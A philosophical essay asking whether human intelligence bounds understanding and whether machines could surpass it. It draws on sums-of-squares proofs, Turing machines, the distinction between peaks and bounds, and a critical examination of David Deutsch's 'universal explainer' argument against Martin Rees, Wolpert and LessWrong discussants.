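# Whether human intelligence is the limit of understanding, and whether AI could reach perfection

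## What it means to understand, and what a limit on understanding could be

Philosophy and the theory of computation both bear on whether human understanding has limits and whether a machine could pass them. Discussions usually start by comparing people with other animals. People can understand quantum theory, the physics of atoms and light, but a chimpanzee cannot, however patiently someone teaches it. Similarly, there may be parts of reality that no person will ever understand but another kind of mind could. In an essay for Prospect, the astronomer Martin Rees suggested that we may be as unaware of some crucial phenomena as a monkey is of the nature of stars and galaxies, and that intelligent machines might get further than we can.

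Some people argue that if machines could understand more than we do, human understanding must have reached a peak. Others deny that there is a peak and say that a machine can only think faster, just as a new computer runs the same programs faster than an old one. Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" and "limit" mean.

### Stating, predicting, checking and understanding

Diophantus, a Greek mathematician of about the third century, noticed that 5 = 2² + 1², that 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each the sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses this theorem to show how much a person can fail to understand about a theorem even with a proof of it.

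A student who has read the theorem in a reliable textbook can state it and knows that it is true. Using it to make predictions takes a little more. Since 65 and 29 (which is 5² + 2²) are both sums of two squares, 65 × 29 = 1885 must be one too, and it is 38² + 21². But someone could make that prediction without a proof, after trying a few hundred cases, and would not know how far the pattern extends. It fails for sums of three squares, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are both such sums but their product, 15, is not.

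Checking a proof removes the doubt. Ordinary school algebra is enough:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²)
= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Each line follows from the one before, so the theorem holds for all whole numbers. But the proof subtracts the term 2abcd in one place and adds it back in another, with no reason given. Avigad remarks that this leaves the result mysterious. He cites the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know not only that every step of a proof is correct, but also why the steps come in that order.

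A different proof gives the reason. It uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. The swap turns a + bi into its "conjugate", a − bi. The product of the two is a² + b², called the norm, so every sum of two squares is the norm of some Gaussian integer. Because the swap preserves multiplication, the norm of a product equals the product of the norms, and the theorem follows in one line. This also explains the odd formula, since (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i.

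Someone who has followed this can do things that someone who only checked the algebra cannot. They can explain that 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways because 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i. Multiplying 2 + i by the first gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by the second gives 8 − i. They can also correctly predict that something similar holds for numbers of the form a² + 2b², with the square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 and 11 both have that form, and so does their product, 33, which is 1² + 2 × 4².

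Philosophers have made this kind of ability central to their accounts of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the view of Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld that people who grasp how things connect can draw new inferences and deal with new cases, as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one. Avigad holds the same view of mathematics. The sense of understanding that matters for the dispute about limits is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases.

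Understanding is different from the feeling of having understood. De Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. So a person's sense of having fully understood a subject is poor evidence of whether they have, and so is a sense of bafflement.

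Not everyone accepts that understanding is a separate achievement. Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities it involves are of the same ordinary kind as those used to test and evaluate hypotheses. In mathematics, the distinction between proofs that show that a theorem is true and proofs that show why it is true goes back to Aristotle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) records serious doubts about it. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that whether a proof explains depends on the context. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos think an explanatory proof is likely to be one that, among other things, lowers the risk of overloading the reader's working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. If they are right, a proof that is opaque to us could be explanatory to a reader with more working memory, and "beyond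 understanding" would always mean beyond the understanding of a particular kind of reader.

I think the distinction survives these doubts, because mathematicians act on it.

 

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, counts it among the simplest problems in mathematics to state. The proof caused an outcry. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, attributed the outcry to a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof, and hardly at all to doubt about the result. Ruelle (2022), in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, writes that a person may be able to verify a long computer proof step by step and still not understand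 the whole.

Understanding may be harder to pass on than knowledge. One person can give another the knowledge that a train leaves at 4:15 just by saying so. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of philosophy, denied that understanding can be passed on this way. Stephen Grimm replies that it sometimes can, since someone who arrives late and says "traffic" has explained the delay completely. But the listener already knows what traffic is and how it affects journeys. Whether a machine could pass its understanding on to us may depend on whether we have, or could acquire, the concepts its explanation needs.

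### Algorithms, Turing machines and universal machines

The claim that machines can only be faster comes from the theory of computation. *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) defines an algorithm as a mechanical, stepwise, deterministic procedure, so it leaves nothing to judgement. For example, a clerk can decide whether a number is the sum of two squares by subtracting 0², 1², 2² and so on, each time from the original number. If any remainder is a square, the answer is yes; if the squares grow larger than the number first, the answer is no. For 65, subtracting 1² leaves 64, which is 8², so the answer is yes. The clerk could follow this procedure without ever making a mistake and still not know why products of such numbers behave as they do.

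In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact definition of an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol in that square determine what it prints there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Two rules are enough to write alternating 0s and 1s for ever on a blank tape: in state A, print 0, move right and go to state B; in state B, print 1, move right and go to state A.

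A Turing machine is simple, but most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for every problem an algorithm can solve, there is a Turing machine that can solve it. The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so a function counts as computable however much of either it needs. Some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, which would make them impossible to compute in practice.

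A machine's rules can be written as a list of symbols and stored on a second machine's tape. A universal machine can read the rules of any other machine and carry them out. Computational universality is this ability to run any program, given enough time and memory. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, because one suitably programmed computer can do them all. His example was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. It would have run about 100 times slower than the machine then working at Manchester, but Turing regarded the two as in a sense equivalent, provided the slower one had enough storage.

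The same reasoning covers an old laptop and a new one. Their processors may have different built-in instructions, but each can run a program that translates the other's instructions into its own. Both will give the same answer for every number when running the test for sums of two squares, as long as the old laptop has enough memory and time. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out the test too. Turing introduced digital computers as machines meant to carry out whatever such a person could.

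The hardware speed analogy extends this from computing to understanding. It compares a superior mind to the new computer and a human mind to the old one. The superior mind does in an afternoon what would take us a century, and it can keep more in view while it works, but it computes nothing that we could not eventually compute. On this view, a machine might understand many things before we do, but we could eventually understand all of them.

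### Peak, bound and ceiling

"Limit" can mean several things. A peak is a point after which an ability stops growing. A bound is a level an ability never exceeds, whether or not it is still growing. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, and so on, keeps growing but never passes 1, so it has a bound but no peak.

A ceiling is a limit on every possible mind, human or machine. One candidate comes from the theory of computation. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. If the Church–Turing thesis is correct, no other algorithm can either, and Tamburrini notes that such results then establish absolute limitations of computing agents. A mind that works by computation could not escape these limits by being larger or faster. But they are limits on what a general method can decide, and it takes a further argument to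 show that they also limit what a mind can understand.

A limit on understanding also depends on whose understanding is meant. Ruelle estimates that human working memory holds about seven objects, so one unaided person can keep very little in mind at once. Writing, mathematical notation, computers and other people extend what a person can understand, and a human mind together with such aids is a scaffolded mind. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up between 10,000 and 20,000 pages, more than anyone could hold in mind at once. The limit could also be that of humanity over the centuries. Avigad ascribes understanding to communities of mathematicians as well as to individuals, and the history of the sums of squares supports this view. Diophantus had numerical examples, but mathematicians did not systematically study the Gaussian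 integers, which show the reason for the pattern, until the nineteenth century.

A limit on what one person can understand alone may not apply to the species. Rees, for instance, writes that some fundamental truths may be too complex for "unaided human brains", and a person could agree with that while still expecting people with computers to understand them. Rees goes further. He doubts that humanity can fully understand physical reality, and he warns that being able to compute something is not the same as having insight into it.

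The physicist David Deutsch holds that no limit on understanding applies only to humans, and he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people and artificial general intelligence have the same range. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky, like Rees, think that the human mind has fixed limits and that some truths may always lie beyond them. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks humans are near the top of what any intelligence could achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that intelligence can go far beyond the human level and that machines could get there.

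## If machines understood more, would humans have reached a peak?

The idea that superior machines would imply a human peak rests on a short argument:

1. Machines can understand more than humans.
2. Anyone whom someone else can surpass has reached a peak.
3. So humans have reached a peak.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false, because people can keep improving after something else understands more than they do. A ten-year-old understands less mathematics than her teacher, but she will understand more next year than she does now. Go players even improved after machines had overtaken them. People who deny that there is a human peak often reject the first premise instead, and say that a machine could only be faster, but the argument fails even if that premise is true.

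### Two numerical examples

Understanding has no agreed unit, but suppose a single number could measure it. Let t be the year, counting from 1 at some starting date.

In the first example, human understanding in year t is t and the machine's is 2t. The machine is always ahead, and its lead keeps growing. But human understanding grows every year, so it has no peak, and it eventually passes any level you choose, so it has no bound. Humans also reach every level the machine reaches, in twice the time: the machine reaches 200 in year 100, and humans reach it in year 200. This example matches the hardware speed analogy for a superior mind.

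In the second example, human understanding in year t is 1 − 1/t and the machine's is always 2. Human understanding is 0 in year 1, 0.5 in year 2, 0.9 in year 10 and 0.99 in year 100. It keeps rising but never reaches 1, so it has a bound but no peak. The machine never improves, so if either has peaked, it is the machine, even though it understands more.

Changing the numbers gives other combinations:

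| Human understanding in year t | Machine's understanding | Is the machine ahead? | Do humans have a bound? | Do humans have a peak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 2t | Yes | No | No |
| 1 − 1/t | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| t until year 10, then always 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| t | 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 − 1/t | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| t until year 10, then always 10 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

The only missing combination is a peak without a bound, which is impossible because an ability that has stopped growing never rises above the level it has reached. Otherwise, you can't infer anything about the last two columns from the fact that the machine is ahead.

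Rees thinks human understanding has a limit, but in the two passages discussed here he does not infer it from the success of machines. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, an essay against the belief in its title, Rees (2014) wrote that the human intellect may "hit the buffers" but that most fields of science surely have a long way to go first. In a later passage, which Afflictor's *It Won’t Be The Minds Of Humans, But Those Of Machines* quotes from the Telegraph, he suggested that humans may already be close to the chemical and metabolic limits on the size and processing power of organic brains. The two passages differ on how near the limit is.

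There could also be a ceiling on understanding that machines would share, and it would limit humans even if no machine ever overtook them. Rees speculated in the New Statesman (2010) that complex collections of atoms, "whether brains or machines", can never understand everything about themselves. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the limits on Turing machines apply to every physical machine, and that greater intelligence could only reduce the computation needed to solve problems, as quantum computers would for factoring large numbers.

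### Always behind, or never able to catch up

The second premise may seem plausible because two different statements sound alike:

- At every time, there is something that the machine understands and humans do not.
- There is something that the machine understands and humans do not understand at any time.

In the first numerical example, the first statement is true and the second is false. The machine always leads, but humans eventually reach every level it has reached. In the second example, both statements are true.

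Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, describes a series of formal systems in mathematical logic that raises the same issue. A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, with rules for proving theorems from them. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom makes a stronger system, but that system cannot prove other true statements, and so on without end. Wolpert concludes that however people augment their brains, they will be weaker than minds with systems higher in the series.

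That would put a bound on humans if they, and everything they could ever build, amounted to one fixed system. But someone who could keep adding the right axioms would reach any given system in this series after enough steps. So although every system has a stronger one above it, the series doesn't settle whether humans are stuck at one place in it.

### A better version of the argument

The argument improves if "understand more" means "understand something that humans could never understand, however long they had":

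1. Machines can understand something that humans could never understand, however long they had.
2. If machines can do that, human understanding has a bound.
3. So human understanding has a bound.

The new second premise is true almost by definition, since it describes something that human understanding never reaches. But the conclusion is now that human understanding has a bound, which does not imply that it has reached a peak. In the second numerical example, humans could never understand anything that required a level of 1.5, but they would still be improving in year 1,000.

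A limit on which things humans can understand would not have to limit how many they understand, or slow their progress. Suppose someone could number all the things there are to understand, and humans could understand only the even-numbered ones. If they learned one each year, they would understand 100 things after 100 years, and the total would eventually pass any number, though they would never understand number 1.

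Wolpert asks whether human science is like this. He suggests that people could enlarge and enrich the science their inborn abilities have produced, but might never gain wholly new kinds of science. Scientists could then go on making discoveries forever without noticing that anything was missing.

We would need a further premise about humans to show that there is a peak. For example, there might be only a finite number of things they can understand, and they might one day have understood them all. Comparing humans with machines cannot establish such a premise.

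### One conditional, used in both directions

The new second premise is that if machines can understand something humans never could, then human understanding is bounded. Both sides can accept this premise, but they use it to argue for opposite conclusions.

Wolpert argues that over the history of life, the highest intelligence of any one species has grown, and so has the range of cognitive abilities across all species. If these trends continue, some future organisms will have abilities that no living species has, and he counts this among his reasons for thinking that human abilities are deficient. However, the trends are evidence only that future minds will be ahead of today's humans, which is true in both numerical examples. To show that humans could never catch up, Wolpert also needs the claim that technology and culture have enlarged our original abilities without adding wholly new ones,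 but he offers that claim only as a possibility.

Deutsch holds that humans can explain anything that is explicable, which would leave nothing for a machine to understand that humans could not. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he rejects the suggestion that another mind could grasp what humans never could, because he thinks it amounts to denying that the world is explicable. DragonGod, a user of the forum LessWrong, reasoned similarly in the post *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid?*, writing that a concept no human could ever grasp seems like one that no agent could grasp.

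Logicians call the forward argument modus ponens and the backward one modus tollens. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, points out that when two people argue in these opposite ways, the logical form of their arguments cannot show who is right, because both arguments are valid and each can be rewritten in the other form. This is a particular problem for someone who has no opinion yet and wants to know whom to believe.

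Mathematicians also have to choose between rejecting an assumption and accepting its strange consequence. The essay *One Man’s Modus Ponens* quotes two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Suppose first that some fraction p/q is a solution of x² = 2. Then p² = 2q². But 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so some number would have to be both even and odd. Mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. Now suppose that x² = −1 has a solution. It cannot be positive or negative, because the square of either is positive, and it cannot be 0. This time, mathematicians accept a number that is neither positive, negative nor zero. They call it i, and it is used to build the Gaussian integers.

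In both cases an assumption leads to something strange. Mathematicians reject the first assumption because a whole number that is both even and odd would contradict the rest of arithmetic. They accept the second because a number with no sign contradicts only an expectation about numbers. Deutsch treats a mind that understands what humans never could as a contradiction, like the first case, while Wolpert treats it as contrary only to expectation, like the second.

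The conditional limits what a person can consistently believe, as Williamson shows using probabilities. Someone who is sure of the conditional and 90% confident that machines can understand something humans never could must be at least 90% confident that humans have a bound. If that person is instead 90% confident that humans have no bound, they must be at least 90% confident that machines can understand no such thing.

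Human understanding could have a limit that no machine can exceed, perhaps because the same limit applies to both. So even a proof that machines can surpass us only in speed would not show that human understanding is unlimited.

*One Man's Modus Ponens* also quotes the writer Gary Drescher's distinction between countering an argument, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, which means finding a false premise or a step that does not follow. Running the conditional the other way only counters an opponent's argument. To get further, each side needs independent evidence about whether human understanding has a limit. The case against a limit starts from the universality of computers, and the case for one starts from the human brain's fixed, evolved structure.

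### Does it matter whether a machine is only faster?

DragonGod accepted that an AI could have a larger working memory, better recall, a longer attention span and faster processing than any human, and might work on many tasks at once. It might soon solve problems that would take human scientists centuries. But DragonGod doubted that it could solve any problem humans never would, the way humans solve problems chimpanzees never will.

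In a second LessWrong post, DragonGod made the question more exact by asking whether human brains are universal, meaning that they could eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent could learn. The question was what human civilisation, rather than any individual, could solve within the lifetime of the universe without building a human-level AI.

DragonGod needed to exclude AI from the tools that humans could use. As one reply pointed out, if people can use any computer they can build, then humans can by definition solve any problem an AI solves. But they might not understand the solution. The same reply observed that when someone asks why one move in Go is better than another, sometimes the only good answer is that the program AlphaGo prefers it.

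The time limit matters too. Another reply imagined a problem so large that an AI would need a considerable part of the universe's lifetime to work on it, while humans, being slower, might run out of time. DragonGod conceded that the AI might then be more powerful by the stated definition, but still felt that it was only more efficient. In the first numerical example, if everything ended in year 1,000, humans would finish at level 1,000 and the machine at level 2,000. Only time would have stopped humans from reaching the levels in between.

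Several people objected that the question had little practical importance. One said DragonGod was asking whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand even in a billion years. This person had no idea of the answer and did not think it mattered for AI risk or any other practical purpose. Another said that if an AI became powerful enough to destroy humanity, it would make no difference whether its advantage was in quality or quantity. A third gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could presumably learn to make it, given a teacher and enough time, but during the battle he has no idea what is going on.

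The objection is correct about contests and emergencies. A cure that human researchers would find in 500 years doesn't help a patient who needs it this year. But the delay is irrelevant to whether human understanding has a limit.

One reply challenged DragonGod's reasoning by asking which part of it a chimpanzee could not have applied to ants shortly before humans appeared. DragonGod found the comparison powerful but was not convinced. I think it exposes a weakness. DragonGod argued partly that there seem to be no useful things a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) could do that humans never could. But a mind with limited understanding might also be unable to think of any examples, so DragonGod needs some other reason to believe that human brains are universal.

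## Universality: the argument that faster hardware cannot understand more

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, offers the kind of reason that DragonGod needed. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that human minds are already universal, so no machine or alien could understand anything that people never could. He was replying to Rees's comparison of our limits with a chimpanzee's. The argument has three premises:

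1. If another mind understands something that humans cannot, then either it has more speed and memory or it is a different kind of mind.
2. People can make up for any lack of speed and memory with tools.
3. If the difference were one of kind, part of the world would be inexplicable, and believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch concludes that humans can understand whatever any mind can.

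The first premise holds as long as "kind" covers every difference except speed and memory, which includes both the parts a brain is made of and the program it runs. Deutsch dealt with these two separately in the interview *David Deutsch*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine capable of every type of human thought, would not be fundamentally more intelligent than we are. He answered that the brain's hardware can run any program, given enough time and memory, and that people already have a program that can explain anything that can be explained. Deutsch calls a being with such a program a universal explainer. It can, in principle, create and understand any explanation that any other being can.

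### The hardware half

If brains are computationally universal, as laptops are, another brain or machine can only do better by having more speed or memory. Deutsch argues that people could acquire more of both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He told the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that if an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, no law of physics would stop us from enlarging the brain. Patel doubted that this would be easy, but Deutsch's argument requires only that it be possible.

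Deutsch argues that if a superior mind had a special organ that ours lacks, people could build a copy and connect it to their own brains. He gives the example of love. Suppose that a particular part of the brain makes love possible, and that someone is born without it. That part exchanges electrical signals with the rest of the brain and alters the concentrations of chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, and a person fitted with it could feel love. The same goes for an organ of mathematical insight, or an alien's organ for concepts beyond quantum theory, because each would be one more computer.

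In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that the universality of computation is a claim about physical objects, although mathematicians tend to treat it as pure mathematics. He says that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory, but not computers that can compute more than ours, unless quantum theory is wrong. The hardware half of the argument therefore depends on physics and could be false, but anyone who rejects it needs a reason to think that physics allows a more powerful kind of machine.

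Even if universality is true, it proves less than it may seem to, because running a program is not the same as understanding. In an online discussion of Deutsch's book, one commenter said that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that small inputs give numbers far too long to write down. He said he would still not understand what the result meant. Another commenter replied that Deutsch never equates computing with understanding, and would hardly need the idea of a universal explainer if he did.

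Deutsch's own examples support that reply. He told Naval about a network of dominoes arranged so that whether one domino falls depends on a fact about prime numbers. Someone could trace every collision and correctly predict that the domino will stay standing, yet learn nothing about primes. He also described the mathematician David Hilbert going home after a lecture by Einstein and writing down the equations of general relativity. According to Deutsch, Hilbert did not understand what he had written.

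Animals show even more clearly that fast hardware is not enough for understanding. Harris asked why a superintelligent alien could explain the universe to us any more successfully than Deutsch could teach quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch thinks a chicken's neurons are about as fast as ours, but that the chicken lacks the memory and does not know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain does have enough memory. If so, surgery on individual neurons could in principle let a chimpanzee create knowledge as people do, though he thinks it would be immoral to try.

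Deutsch accepts that universal hardware does not make a universal explainer. If he is right about chimpanzees, their brains are good enough and run the wrong program. But then humans might also have good enough brains and lack some better program that another mind runs.

Deutsch could reply that our brains could run the better program too. But he told Patel that transferring a human mind's program into an ape would create a person with deficient brain hardware, not an ape that understood physics. By the same reasoning, an alien's program running in a human brain might just be an alien with human neurons. The hardware half of the argument shows that a human brain, suitably enlarged, could run any mind's program. To show that people can understand everything, Deutsch must also show that the program they already have isn't missing anything.

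### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks many systems gain unlimited range all at once, through what looks like a small improvement. He calls this the jump to universality and introduces it with number systems, according to *Book Review*, an online summary of his book.

Counting 1,888 sheep with tally marks takes 1,888 strokes. Roman numerals shorten this to thirteen letters, MDCCCLXXXVIII, but if the largest symbol is M, for a thousand, writing a million takes a thousand Ms. The ancient Greek system could not write numbers above a certain size. Our Hindu-Arabic system has only ten digits, but the value of each depends on its position, so every extra digit multiplies the range by ten. A million takes seven digits, and there is no largest number the system can write.

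With our ten digits, we can write every whole number. Computers use only two digits, and a system with sixty would make most large numbers shorter, but neither can express a whole number that ours can't. Similarly, no computer can run a program that a universal computer can't.

The jump also requires error correction. If a friend with a thick accent says a sentence, you can repeat it in your own accent, because each sound only has to be close enough for you to recognise the word. Small errors then disappear instead of adding up. Without this kind of correction, a long chain of reasoning would accumulate errors until it was useless.

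Deutsch believes that human thought has made this jump. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create all new knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, a method that isn't tied to any subject. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create understanding in fundamentally the same way. Another mind could guess faster, remember more or start out with better knowledge, but it would have no higher method. Artificial scientists, he writes in a passage from the book quoted by *Book Review*, will never use concepts that humans are "inherently incapable of understanding".

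His evidence that explaining is all or nothing comes partly from animals. The psychologist Richard Byrne found that apes can use tools and copy complicated actions from each other without knowing what each part of the behaviour is for. This looks like understanding, but they can do it by breaking the behaviour into parts, much as a grammarian parses a sentence.

Patel suggested a harder case, in which a cat works out that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a conjecture followed by a test. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too.

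Deutsch replied that the cat has none. Its genes contain a sophisticated program for moving around in places it has never seen, and another cat would do the same in its position. He contrasted this with a dog stuck in a bush, which can only shake itself because its program doesn't allow for making things temporarily worse in order to get out. People can tell each other a story about a wolf that nearly ate them, which no animal can do, and Deutsch regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as explaining.

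If he is right about animals, humans can do something that no other species on Earth can, but it doesn't follow that they can understand everything. Similarly, our number system can represent every whole number with ten digits and a rule about position, but 1/2, the square root of 2 and i each needed a further idea. As someone pointed out on LessWrong, nobody knows what a system for every possible kind of number would be.

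"Universal" always means universal over some range. A universal numeral system can represent every whole number, and a universal computer can compute every function that a Turing machine can, a range mathematicians can define exactly. Nobody has a similarly exact definition of all possible explanations, so nobody can prove that guessing and criticising will reach them all.

A defender of Deutsch could answer that the history of numbers supports him. People who began by counting sheep eventually got to the imaginary number i with the same kind of brain, by noticing what their old system couldn't do and extending it. So an explainer that can extend its own language isn't confined to the one it started with. This is good evidence that humans can escape limits they notice, but Rees and Deutsch disagree about whether there are limits humans could never notice.

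Deutsch is more cautious here than his conclusion suggests. He only guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He also allows that there could be several levels of universality between AI and universal explainers, but tentatively assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them. But if there could be more than one level below us, he needs a further reason to rule out a level above us.

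### Inexplicable to humans, or to everyone?

If a distant civilisation had a complete and correct explanation of something, but no human could follow it however long they tried, that thing would have an explanation and still be inexplicable to humans. In his third premise, Deutsch treats being inexplicable to humans as the same as having no explanation. He writes that if we are "qualitatively unable" to understand what another intelligence can, the world is not explicable.

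The two would be equivalent if humans were universal explainers, because humans could then grasp an explanation of anything that has one. But he is trying to prove that humans are universal explainers, so assuming it would make his argument circular.

Deutsch has a better defence, which is to ask what the idea of a limit on human understanding explains. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld. Deutsch says that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we need never have given up such myths. In his view, a good explanation accounts for what we see and is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The Persephone myth would explain winter just as well with another goddess or another reason for the journey. "It is beyond the human mind" is even easier to vary, since anyone can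 say it about any problem they have failed to solve.

Deutsch made a similar point when Patel asked whether some problems, such as why there is something rather than nothing, might be insoluble. He admitted that no experiment could prove him wrong, because his view is philosophical. But he compared the claim that a problem is insoluble to the claim that a robot with prepared remarks had replaced Patel a minute earlier. The robot claim might be hard to disprove, but that is no reason to believe it, and in Deutsch's view anyone who says something is impossible has to explain why.

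Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system's axioms cannot settle a statement, as Gödel did. Such statements are called undecidable. Deutsch accepts these proofs but denies that they prevent us from understanding the laws of physics. If a law contained an undecidable function, physicists could write the function as f(x) and study its properties, even though they could not calculate its values. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the law.

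Deutsch claims that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge, which he calls the "momentous dichotomy". Harris wondered whether this was a trick with words, and compared it to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of a perfect being. Deutsch reasons that if people could never bring about some change, whatever they knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, explained by a law of nature or a consequence of one.

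Harris imagined two surgeons on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. A friend has appendicitis, and they know exactly how to operate but have nothing to make a scalpel from. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge could save the friend on the island, and said that this too is a restriction the laws of nature impose on people in a particular place. He said his argument was not a verbal trick, because rejecting its conclusion would let the supernatural back in, but he added that he could not prove the conclusion.

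The dichotomy is compatible with a limit on human understanding. When a person comes to understand a theory, their brain changes physically. Either the laws of nature forbid that change in a brain like ours or the right knowledge could bring it about, and the dichotomy doesn't settle which. In Deutsch's own account, a chicken's mind is limited because it has too little memory and the wrong program. These are natural causes, so we can think that a chicken will never understand quantum computation, or that humans have limits too, without believing in the supernatural.

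He can reply that humans, unlike chickens, can explain things and so are not limited in the same way, but this repeats the software half of the argument. The comparison with the supernatural does support a rule for research, that scientists should never accept "we can't understand this" as the reason for a failure unless someone can explain why. Rees could follow that rule and still be right that there are things we will never understand.

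### If humans are universal, why do they differ so much?

Patel asked Deutsch whether every human can explain what the cleverest humans can. He said that about 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level in the National Adult Literacy Survey and could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the idea of universal explainers fails if these people could not have created the theory of quantum computing.

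Deutsch accepted that brain damage can leave a person unable to do such tasks, but he thought 24% of the population was far too many for hardware to be the cause. He attributed the difference to software, which for him includes what people have learned, what they want to learn and how well their existing ideas prepare them for it. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's work, would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about his brain prevents him, but he will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate a couple of generations ago, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

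When Patel asked whether people with the lowest scores could learn about quantum computing, Deutsch said they could, though they might first have to learn much of the culture around it, including its habits of logical argument, as someone from a prehistoric society would.

Patel found it simpler to suppose that some people have less powerful brains. Otherwise, he said, it is mysterious that the same people would choose both lower test scores and worse-paid jobs. He also cited studies of identical twins adopted by different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as for one person taking the test on two different days.

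Deutsch replied that the studies cannot control for everything. He suggested that the real cause might be how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some sense of "well" that nobody has identified. Adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some feature of appearance that identical twins share. Patel objected that this trait would have to be obvious enough for parents to react to it reliably, yet unknown to every researcher. Deutsch said it need not be obvious, because parents take in a huge amount of information about their children without being aware of most of it.

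This is a weak reply by Deutsch's own standard. He could change the age, the treatment or the trait, and the story would fit the twins just as well, so it is easy to vary. Shared genes are a better explanation of why twins in separate homes get similar scores. Deutsch doesn't need to deny that genes matter, since he told Patel that software can be genetic too, and that inborn software can still be changed.

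But the twin studies don't measure what Patel needs either. They show how similar people turned out after the upbringing and education they actually had. Identical twins raised apart in the year 1000 might also have been very similar, and none of them would have understood calculus, which many of their descendants learned at school. The correlation between twins can be high even if both could have learned far more than they did.

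Harris imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had an IQ of 100. He suggested that there would probably be no internet, and that perhaps nobody would ever have thought of a universal computer. Deutsch rejected the assumption about the descendants, because he thinks the next generation's IQ would depend on its culture. But he said that for almost all of human history, nobody could have begun to understand Turing's work. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he describes hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis in which people's brains were adequate but their cultures suppressed new ideas.

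This is his best evidence on the subject. If people with brains much like ours once made almost no progress, and people now build quantum computers, then culture alone can make an enormous difference to what humans understand. But that doesn't show that culture causes all the differences between people alive today.

Someone replying to DragonGod on LessWrong asked whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner. If universality begins at some IQ, why would having ten points fewer take it away, when having ten more only saves time? The commenter suggested that either no human is universal or universality is a matter of degree, in which case some other mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

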